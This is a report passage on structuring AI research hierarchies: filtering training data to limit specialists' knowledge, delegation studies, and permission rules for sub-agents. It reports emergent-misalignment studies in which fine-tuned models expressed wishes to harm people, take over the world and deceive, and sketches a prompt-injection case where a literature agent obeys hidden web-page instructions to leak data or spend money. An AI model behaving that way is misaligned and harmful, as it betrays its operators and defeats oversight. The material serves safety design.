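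The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles to filtering. Cost looks like the smallest of these, since O'Brien and colleagues' multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation that went into training.

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes an attempt to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology by filtering individual tokens, the words or word fragments a model processes. The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. An unfiltered model could match the token-filtered models on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and could match models trained with whole documents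 removed with about 1/30. The effect grew with model size.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter case of metering, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained only on texts dated between 1700 and 1913. Even the example answers used to teach it to follow instructions came from documents of that period. When asked about 1,168 later events, it showed knowledge of the event in at most 0.6% of its answers. Some of this knowledge leaked in through journals that the archive had dated by their first issue, which is how the model knew about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The figure is low partly because the model recalls events poorly, recognising only about a fifth of the earlier ones. It also scored 43% on an easy science test, against 77% for a smaller modern model, though the test's modern language may explain part of the gap.

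Filtering is harder to reverse than training a finished model to suppress what it knows. A few hundred steps of further training can usually undo suppression, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on biothreat text. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing that filtering would cost less than $100. They also trained protein models without viral proteins, then restored the lost performance for less than $80 using mostly public sequences. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively trained a model to be bad at medical text while it was learning everything else. Relearning the subject then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

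An institute that runs its own specialists has little reason to attack them, but it may restore a missing ability by accident. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge missing from O'Brien and colleagues' models. But when Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins alone, it also got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model.

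The more serious gap for a hierarchy is that a specialist can still use knowledge supplied in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and their filtered models answered them well when given a passage containing the answer. A supervisor routinely gives its specialists such passages. Another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, stopped the models from using the passages, but it failed when the researchers combined the passages with further training. Leaving knowledge out of a model can still be useful because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a company could keep sensitive facts in a database and supply them only to users it trusts. A supervisor could similarly supply them to specialists one task at a time, which would leave a record of what each specialist had received.

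### Does narrow training change behaviour elsewhere?

Developers who cannot afford to train a model from scratch often *fine-tune* a general one, which means training it further on examples from a single field. Fine-tuning can improve the model's work in that field while leaving its knowledge of other fields intact, and it sometimes changes how the model behaves in those other fields. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also expressed a wish to harm people and take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

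Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, and had it complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal. One model completed that sentence by ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but described a threat with a gun when trained on insecure code. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were consistently worse after insecure code. The change usually came late, when a model had already learned 93% of the task on average, so stopping early often avoided it. This did not work for training on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models worse before they had properly learned the task.

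The test's questions about harm are closer to medical recklessness than to bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that questions drew less misbehaviour the further they were from the training data in the original model's representations, with an average correlation of −0.73.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items, eight open models and 13 training sets. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, their score is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*), the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. A rise from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The lowest came from an unusual model and may only mean that the fine-tuning barely affected the parts that mattered, while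 the highest came from a model that also lost general ability. Deception rose in every model and had the highest score of the eight behaviours in seven of them. It was already common before fine-tuning, at rates of 46% to 70%, but Schreiber and Goldstein also found their largest effect on deception in GPT-4o. Deception matters to a supervisor because the specialist's own report is often all it has to go on.

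These experiments gave conflicting results on model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility in models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, and their worst result came from one with 14 billion. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A specialist therefore can't be assumed safe because it is small or because a similar one passed its tests.

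Narrow training on sound material appears to be much less risky. When Domingues and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with good answers to the same questions, the models' scores stayed near zero. A statistics analyst fine-tuned on careful analyses would resemble those models, but one fine-tuned on thousands of published analyses, many of them misleading, would be closer to the harmful cases. Reading the training examples may not reveal the problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model misaligned by training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those sequences could become misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Developers now often use "distillation" to mean training a small model on a larger one's output. An audit of that output, unlike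 an audit of Drexler's metered lessons, may miss what the small model learns from it.

### The four specialists in the drug programme

The structure predictor's abilities are already narrow. Since the programme concerns a bacterium, the institute could also use a predictor trained without viral proteins and probably lose nothing, but this would not add much protection. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points when predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch.

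The statistics analyst could be narrow too. It could receive a table of measurements with coded compound names and return the size and uncertainty of each effect, which requires statistics but hardly any biology. It then could not flag that a surprisingly good result might come from a contaminated sample, so someone else would have to check for that.

The literature reader has to stay general because the relevant field isn't known in advance. A reader without medical knowledge would miss the paper reporting that a similar compound damaged patients' kidneys. The institute can still restart the reader for each question and limit its tools to search.

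The planner is the difficult case. A fully narrow planner could be an optimisation program that takes a list of compounds, bacterial strains and prices and returns a table of doses and repeats. It could not email a supplier or reinterpret its goal, but it also could not respond to a note from the laboratory head that an incubator had been running warm.

A language model trained without medical text would be a compromise. Judging by Rathi and Radford's results, it could keep enough biology to plan a test of whether compound 12 kills the bacterium, but it might spend the budget on testing doses that no patient could survive. The supervisor could include a safe limit with the task, and the planner could probably use it. However, the supervisor would then have to foresee which medical facts the planner would need, and avoiding that work was part of the reason to delegate. None of these experiments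 compared a narrow planner with a general one, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Restarting the planner for each batch would have a smaller drawback. The planner would lose its record that a strain had failed to grow in March, but it could get that fact from a catalogue of past experiments, which the laboratory head could also read. If the institute made the predictor, the analyst and the planner all narrow, only the supervisor and the reader could detect that an experiment made no medical sense, and both run on the same model.

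## Dividing research among specialists

The less a specialist knows, the more the research depends on how the supervisor divides the work. If the supervisor overlooks a question, every specialist may do its own part correctly, and no report will show that the question was missed.

### Answering a hard question through smaller ones

AI safety researchers studied this kind of division before language models could carry it out. *Factored Cognition* describes an attempt by the research organisation Ought to solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who mostly do not know the overall purpose. In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand tasks to 100 fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the group thinks for more than 2,500 hours in total, although no one thinks for more than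 15 minutes.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks too large for a person to judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's public transport. A person *H* splits the question into sub-questions, copies of a model *X* answer them, and *H* combines the answers. In the transport example, the sub-questions cover usefulness, cost and risk, and cost splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption. *H* applies human values when deciding how to weigh the answers. They then train *X* to predict what *H* and the copies conclude together. This improves *X*, so the next round starts with more capable copies.

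Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. One gave the model a fixed shuffle of 64 items and asked where an item would end up after many repetitions. Its position after 2*k* shuffles can be found by asking where it is after *k*, then where an item starting from there would be after another *k*. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can divide up real tasks.

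The shuffle is easy to split into sub-questions because each one contains everything needed to answer it. Factored cognition assumes that a worker can solve every part without the context of the whole. Ought tested how far this assumption holds by showing people a single step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Participants could reject some invalid arguments because a step looked implausible. Research often needs more context than that. Suppose a chemist at a planning meeting hears someone propose compound 12, remembers that it would not dissolve last month, and says so without being asked. A specialist that only answers the question it receives has no opportunity to do this.

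Iterated amplification can also tolerate a less efficient division of work than a research hierarchy can. A team of model copies only has to answer better than a single copy, however wastefully, because its answers serve as training examples for a model that can later handle the whole question itself. A research hierarchy has to divide the work every time it runs, so any inefficiency recurs. The division does give people a record of intermediate answers, which may be more informative than one model's account of its own reasoning. In *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* (2023), models that worked through sub-questions gave explanations that better reflected how they had reached their answers. Their accuracy sometimes approached that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

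### From query to cited answer

In the research system that Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent plans how to answer the user's question. It saves the plan outside its context window, because it could lose the plan if the window passed 200,000 tokens. It then divides the question among sub-agents, typically three to five, which search in parallel. Each sub-agent evaluates what it finds, looks for gaps and refines its next search before reporting back. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to create more sub-agents. Once it has enough information, a separate citation agent matches the claims to the documents that support them, and the user receives the answer.

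Claude Opus 4 leading sub-agents that ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The system did especially well on questions with many separate parts, such as one that asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The lead agent divided the search among sub-agents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed. The sub-agents hardly needed each other's findings, because the membership of one company's board does not depend on another's.

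The multi-agent system also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both the division of work and the additional computation.

Early versions of Anthropic's system created 50 sub-agents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The engineers responded with more detailed assignments and rules for how many agents to use: one for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Human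 testers also noticed that the agents chose content farms with high search rankings over academic papers, so the engineers added guidance on choosing sources.

### Scientific systems and the decisions people kept

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, divides research by role. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent turns it into a plan and assigns work to specialised agents. One generates hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third ranks them in a tournament of pairwise debates. Others improve the leading ideas, group similar ones and look for faults that recur in the reviews. All the agents work on the same question, so the question does not need separable parts.

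People chose the problems and could add their own ideas or criticism. Experts selected which of the AI system's proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia to test, and some of these inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Other collaborators used miniature liver tissue to test proposed targets for treating liver scarring. The system also suggested how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species. Its leading explanation matched a result that researchers at Imperial College London had not yet published. That was a good test of the hypothesis, but the researchers already knew that the question was worth asking.

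In Stanford's Virtual Lab, the AI principal investigator and its AI scientists had more say over the method. They chose to modify four existing nanobodies (small antibody fragments) and combined three existing programs into a workflow for doing so. The human team then tested 92 designs in the laboratory and found two that bound better to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus and still bound strongly to the original. In both projects, people set the problem and ran the laboratory tests, while the AI systems did most of the work of dividing up the research in between.

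Later systems differ in how much of the division their designers fix in advance. MADDIE has four set workers, while *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the supervisor build a new sub-agent for each sub-task by choosing its instructions, context, tools and underlying model. The supervisor cannot act on the task itself and can only delegate or finish. Using Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra solved 80% of the tasks in GAIA, a test of practical multi-step questions, against 66% for the best rival system on the same model. Creating sub-agents as needed means engineers don't have to foresee every role, but also that nobody can review the list of specialists before the work begins.

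### Does a team beat one agent with the same budget?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and nine models. It kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using more computation.

| Structure | Who communicates | Average success | Turns per task | Error factor in the run records |
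|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents only submit results, which a final step joins together | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A supervisor with each agent | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A supervisor with each agent, and some agents with one another | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

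On average, a supervised team did about as well as one agent and took almost four times as many turns, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, the team raised success from the single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the team's success was half that of a single agent. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it, while the team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

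On web search, the supervised team outperformed the single agent by only 0.2%. The models and questions differed from those in Anthropic's evaluation, but the result suggests that much of Anthropic's gain came from the extra tokens.

The error factors in the table estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused, so a factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Wrong answers can be compared by dividing a team's failure rate by the single agent's. For independent agents this gives (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18, or 18% more failures. Supervised teams failed almost exactly as often as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account, the error factor no longer predicted performance on its own. The independent teams were also a weak comparison, because the final step joined their answers without checking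 whether they agreed.

Supervision reduced some kinds of mistake. Supervised teams lost track of facts established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for agents working alone. In web search tests that mixed strong and weak models, strong sub-agents under a weak supervisor did better than weak sub-agents under a strong one. This result concerns the quality of the output, and a weak supervisor may still be worse at recognising a bad report.

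Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The threshold comes from two coefficients in their statistical model, one for the benefit of more agents (0.040) and one for how quickly that benefit shrinks as the single agent improves (0.236). The benefit reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17 in standardised units, which they convert to a success rate of roughly 45%. The first coefficient is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the exact figure is unreliable. Adding agents can also fail to help below the threshold. In a test of command-line work, a single agent solved only 34.4% of the tasks, and a supervised team did 19.2% worse.

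### Choosing when to delegate

The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 166 office and research tasks, letting the main agent decide whether to delegate. They had judged in advance that 89 tasks called for sub-agents and 77 did not. GPT-5.6 Sol used sub-agents in 93.5% of the tasks that did not need them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often, but failed to delegate in 39.3% of the tasks where it should have. Both models performed worse and cost more with sub-agents available than as single agents.

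Most of the open models improved, usually at extra cost. Qwen 3.8 Max solved 10.2 percentage points more tasks for about $1 more per task. Kimi K3 gained as much while spending $0.40 less. But Ding and colleagues found that in 305 of the 625 cases across all the models where the option to delegate had helped, the main agent had done the whole task itself. The instructions about delegation had apparently led it to a better way of working alone.

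Ding and colleagues also gave one model their own ideal plan for each task, to see what near-perfect delegation would achieve. Their cost score, *s* / (*m* + *s*), where *s* is the single agent's cost and *m* the team's, was 0.236, so the team cost about 3.2 times as much on the tasks it solved. The team needed about 13% fewer steps by their measure of efficiency but succeeded about as often as the single agent, which suggests that good delegation can make work faster without improving the answers.

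*The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026), a study by the software company Writer, suggests that weaker models struggle to delegate. Writer tested six models on 22 business tasks and found delegation reliable enough to use with only the two strongest. If this pattern holds, the models that are best at managing sub-agents will often have the least need for them. However, the sample is small, and Writer was testing its own product.

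### Teams that divide the work themselves

A supervisor can also let the specialists divide some of the work themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents with identical instructions searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were genuine and new. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the 45 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each on a part of the code assigned by the researchers, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

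The team found roughly ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents found three, but this comparison overstates the team's advantage. About half of the team's flaws were outside the core code, where the independent agents had to look. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate. Only 12 flaws were found by both, which is a reason to use both methods when thorough coverage matters. Fixed assignments make it clear which areas have been searched, but they also rule out discoveries outside those areas.

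In that experiment, an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil another agent's work, so Anthropic also had teams of agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, where the parts had to fit together. Some teams organised themselves, some received set roles, and some had one agent as chief executive assigning work. The structure made little difference. All the games were bad, and all the agents lacked judgement about games, which appointing a chief executive did not fix. With 80 agents, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and completed most of its changes.

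Structure made far more difference in a mathematical system from Northeastern and Stanford universities. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose "agent management science", a field that would draw on research into human organisations. They noticed that groups of agents tend to get stuck on one line of reasoning, which they call an idea basin. Their phased system first explores alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer. On 23 of the hardest problems in a research mathematics benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% with independent agents, 57% with a team of four and 78% with the phased system. Each problem counts for more than four percentage points, but a rise from about 8 solutions to 18 is still large.

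Like Google's co-scientist, this system separates proposing from checking and does not need to divide the problem. That suits mathematics, where an agent that checks a proof can usually see everything relevant to it. In another of Lattimer and colleagues' experiments, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. Which arrangement did better depended on the task, and the difference was as much as 13 percentage points.

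### Which research tasks agents complete alone

Dividing research among specialists is useful only if they can do the tasks they are given. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of agents working inside the company rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

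Success rates varied more by type of work than these averages suggest. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If launching and monitoring succeeded independently, an agent would do both for the same run about 28% of the time (0.35 × 0.79). A supervisor that splits a project into such steps has to plan for the weakest one, perhaps by giving it to a person. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

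OpenAI's researchers mostly divide the work themselves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), they often run several agents at once but rarely leave high-level planning to them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an August 2026 experiment that suggests why. Agents received the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course.

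Two cases are thin evidence, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, the failures were in choosing what to pursue and when to backtrack. In a hierarchy the supervisor makes those choices, so adding specialists would not have fixed the problem.

### The case for fewer sub-agents

One common reason for adding sub-agents is that a single agent has too many tools. A blog summary of Anthropic's guidance (gu-log, 2026) describes an agent that kept choosing the wrong operation from more than 40. The errors disappeared after its developers split it into specialists with 8 to 10 tools each. However, the supervisor then had to route each request and could send it to the wrong specialist.

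Anthropic has also advised developers to undo such splits. Claude briefs' *Agent Decomposition* (2026) describes a workshop in London where a member of the company's applied AI team rebuilt Stock Pilot, an inventory assistant that had grown to 400 lines of instructions, too many tools and several sub-agents. The new version replaced most of this with code and separate sets of instructions, called skills. It kept one sub-agent to make forecasts, so the agent that talks to customers does not also make them. Notes on the workshop by jc-aiwiki give the general advice that developers should fold sub-agents back into the main agent as models get stronger. According to the notes, sub-agents are still useful for running a large search in parallel and for getting a fresh view from an agent that did not do the original work, such as a code reviewer.

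In 2025, Cognition, the software company that makes the coding agent Devin, objected to teams of agents because information gets lost between them. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a sub-agent can answer a well-defined question but lacks the context to make decisions that affect the rest of a program. It can still keep the details of an investigation from filling the main agent's context. Sub-agents can therefore gather information while one agent makes all the connected decisions.

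Merging all the agents into one makes oversight harder in ways that success rates do not measure. The merged agent holds every permission the separate agents had. If the drug programme's supervisor absorbed the planner and the reader, the system that reads unfamiliar web pages could also order experiments. People would also have fewer messages to inspect, although with fewer messages there are fewer places for a fact to get lost.

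### When to split a research question

The simplest test is to give one agent the whole job and the same budget that the team would have. If it does well, there is little to gain from a team. If it does badly, a split is more likely to help when most of the following are true:

- The supervisor can state each part completely before work starts.
- The answer to one part does not change what another part should have asked.
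- The material is too large for one context window, or a faster answer is worth paying for.
- Someone can check each part without doing it again.

The drug programme's literature search meets these conditions fairly well. One reader can look for earlier attempts to block the enzyme, another for signs of resistance and a third for harm to patients, and each can return passages that the supervisor can look up. Choosing the next batch of compounds does not meet them, because every measurement affects which compound to try next. One agent should therefore make that choice using all the results.

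The need for control can justify dividing the work even when these conditions do not. The institute might keep the planner separate because the planner spends money, and have a fresh agent review the analyst's conclusions, even if a single agent would be cheaper and just as accurate. The programme director should also see the supervisor's list of sub-questions before the specialists begin. The list takes a few minutes to read, and at that point the director can still easily notice that no specialist is looking into kidney damage.

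## Writing assignments and granting permissions

Once the director has approved the list of sub-questions, the supervisor has to turn each one into an assignment. A specialist that receives only a question has to guess what the answer is for and how far it may go to get it. Besides the task itself, an assignment should give:

- the purpose of the task
- the limits on what the specialist may do
- the form of the answer
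- the test that the answer will face
- the budget of money, time and computation
- the conditions under which the specialist must stop and ask

OpenAI's *Multi agent*, a guide for developers, has shorter advice, which is to give each task a clear question and an expected result. That is enough for the guide's example, in which two sub-agents each review a set of release notes without special tools, but not for a planner that spends money.

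Missing information often goes unnoticed because the recipient guesses it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as plain text, without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the airport field would be empty and the booking agent would stop and ask. Reid and colleagues rate such forms, which they call structured handoffs, among the most effective controls they discuss. A form catches only missing answers, though, so it would still look complete if the chatbot guessed the airport.

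### Matching the assignment to the task

How much the supervisor has to write depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list 11 properties to consider, and two matter especially here. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility is how far they can undo its effects. The statistics analyst's work is easy to check and discard, so a short assignment is enough. A literature summary is easy to discard but hard to check, so its assignment should require a supporting passage for every claim. A laboratory order uses money and samples that nobody can recover. Its assignment needs firm limits and clear conditions for stopping, because checking the result comes too late to prevent the loss.

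A third property, contextuality, covers how much background a task needs and how sensitive that background is. The need to protect sensitive background can conflict with the advice to state the purpose. If the planner belonged to an outside laboratory, explaining why compound 12 looks promising could reveal the institute's unpublished results. The supervisor could still say that the result will help decide whether to begin animal tests.

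Tomašev and colleagues also propose *contract-first decomposition*, under which a supervisor delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complicated to verify, the supervisor keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check. For example, nobody can directly check whether compound 12 is a promising drug, but a laboratory can check whether it dissolves, whether it kills the bacterium in a dish and whether the same dose harms kidney cells. The specialist learns in advance what evidence it must supply, and declines the task if it cannot.

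This works less well for judgements. A compound could pass all three tests and still make a poor drug, so someone has to decide what the results mean together. In this programme that is the director's job, and splitting the question further would not remove the need for it. Writing contracts and checking results also take effort, so Tomašev and colleagues would exempt short, predictable tasks with little at stake.

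### Orders that a specialist does not question

An assignment can be complete but wrong, and the specialist may have the first chance to notice the error. Suppose the supervisor misplaces a decimal point and asks for tests at ten times the intended dose. The specialist planning the tests could query the figure, but research on human organisations suggests two reasons why it might not.

In aviation, an *authority gradient* is a difference in rank or experience large enough to impede communication. Senior people leave things out because they assume their juniors know them, and juniors hesitate to object. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar between AI systems. A supervisor may overestimate what a specialist can do, and a specialist trained to agree and follow instructions may not challenge the supervisor.

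The *zone of indifference* is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about whether they make sense. In current models, safety training and system instructions set its limits. Giving a dish of bacteria ten times the intended dose breaks no safety rule, so the planner may order it without questioning the amount. In a longer chain of agents, each one could pass the mistake on for the same reason.

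Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an order that is permissible but ambiguous in context, or to ask a human to check it. They warn that people who receive too many such requests start approving them without reading them, but they do not say how ambiguous an order must be to justify a request. The supervisor can reduce the problem by writing specific stopping conditions into the assignment, so that it relies less on the specialist's readiness to object.

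### The permission rule

An assignment tells a specialist what it may do, while its permissions determine what it can do. They should follow this rule:

> A specialist's permissions must be a subset of the permissions of whoever assigned the task, and they expire with the task.

Tomašev and colleagues call the first half privilege attenuation, and add that the subset should contain only what the task requires. Without that condition, a specialist with all the supervisor's permissions would satisfy the rule, because every set is a subset of itself. If *A* is the set of permissions the assigner holds and *N* the set the task needs, the specialist's set *S* must satisfy *S* ⊆ *A* ∩ *N*. Tomašev and colleagues are less strict about expiry. They would limit permissions to the length of the task where the stakes are high, but allow standing permissions for routine work that people can easily reverse.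 A small institute hardly needs that exception, since software can issue new permissions with each assignment. Expiry also limits the damage if nobody withdraws a permission sooner.

Many problems begin when a new agent inherits all of its parent's permissions. Suppose the supervisor can search the web, send email, read the institute's unpublished results and spend $50,000 on experiments. It creates a literature reader with the same permissions. The reader opens a web page containing hidden instructions for AI agents to email any unpublished data to a certain address. If the reader follows them, it leaks the results, and different instructions could have made it spend the budget. A reader that could only search the web might still return a misleading report, but it could not leak the results or spend the budget. The risk grows when agents that inherit permissions create more agents. If the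 reader creates five sub-agents to search faster, seven systems can now spend the $50,000, and six of them are reading unfamiliar web pages.

Narrow permissions do not stop one specialist from using another's permissions. The reader might write in its report that the planner should order a certain test, and the planner might treat this as an instruction. Security engineers call a system a *confused deputy* when a party that lacks its permissions gets it to misuse them. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible, since they tend to trust what other agents send them. They recommend checking authority again at every privileged action. The planner's order for a test would then go through only if it matched the planner's current assignment.

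An agent could also try to get around its limits by launching another agent with permissions it lacks. The subset rule prevents this if software outside the agents enforces it.

Under this rule, the supervisor can let the planner order experiments only if it is allowed to order them too, even though it never needs to. It therefore accumulates every permission that any of its specialists needs. The institute can avoid this by making the laboratory head the assigner for the ordering permission, granting it directly to the planner one batch at a time. This takes more time, but it also means that a person must approve the one action in the programme that nobody can undo.

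Tools do not always allow such fine distinctions. Tomašev and colleagues noted in February 2026 that the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting models to tools, gave an agent access to either all of a tool's functions or none. They suggest tokens that carry their own restrictions, such as read-only access to a single project folder. Each agent in a chain could add further restrictions. They only sketch this design and did not test it.

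### How intent is lost along a chain

Software can enforce a spending cap, but many restrictions exist only in words. Suppose the laboratory head allows only strains from the institute's own collection, because using patients' samples would require their consent. The supervisor tells the planner to use "available strains". The planner asks a sub-agent to choose from "strains we can get this month", and the sub-agent finds a hospital that can send some. Each instruction is a reasonable paraphrase of the one before, but the restriction has been lost.

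If a restriction has probability *p* of surviving each handover, independently of the others, it survives *n* handovers with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per handover, one restriction survives five handovers about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and three restrictions all survive only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The 95% is an assumption, and real losses will depend on the wording, since a number is easier to pass on intact than a reason. Later agents may also fail to correct the loss. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure and later agents corrected few of the earlier errors.

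The obvious remedy is to restate the original limits at every level. Suppose only the last agent chooses strains. If it reads the laboratory head's own words and overlooks them 5% of the time, it respects the restriction 95% of the time instead of 77%. If all five agents make choices that could break the restriction, the chance that all of them comply is still 77%. But one agent's lapse no longer removes the restriction for the agents below it, and the next agent can see that its instructions conflict with the original limits. Software should copy the text, because an agent that rewrites the limits can leave them out.

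Splitting tasks no more than necessary also helps, because it keeps the chain short. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get renewed authority from a person. Within a single institute, only the second option is much use, since the planner cannot pay for a ruined experiment.

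### What developers tell their models

A specialist also needs guidance on how much weight to give the messages it receives. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a Claude model that directs other Claude models counts as an operator, a user or both for each of them. It should treat whatever they send back as information, even if it contains instructions. If the reader's report recommends an experiment, for example, the supervisor should consider the recommendation but need not follow it.

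Under its constitution, Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager. It should follow reasonable instructions without needing a reason, but give less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do. This makes a sub-agent easy to direct, but it also gives it a wide zone of indifference (the range of instructions it follows without questioning them). Operators cannot give users more trust than the operators themselves have, which resembles the permission rule. Whether a supervisor counts as an operator or a user depends on context, and users get slightly less latitude. Anthropic expects to publish more detailed guidance on systems with several agents.

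OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has models follow a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. In a hierarchy of AI systems, the practical question is where a supervisor's message ranks when it conflicts with instructions from the people who built the system.

Both companies describe how their models are meant to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect its specification, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. Anyone building a hierarchy should therefore test it, for example by putting an unauthorised order in a specialist's report and seeing whether the supervisor obeys. This test is especially useful if the supervisor and its specialists come from different developers.

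Clear roles may also improve the work. Anthropic has observed that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they work as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

### What users report going wrong

The best evidence on how assignments fail comes from people who themselves delegate to agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analyses 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model searched the posts for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect, excluding those where the agent simply lacked the ability, and found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. The paper sorts them into 23 categories in seven groups, a scheme called MANDATE.

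| Group | Share of reported failures | Most common category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
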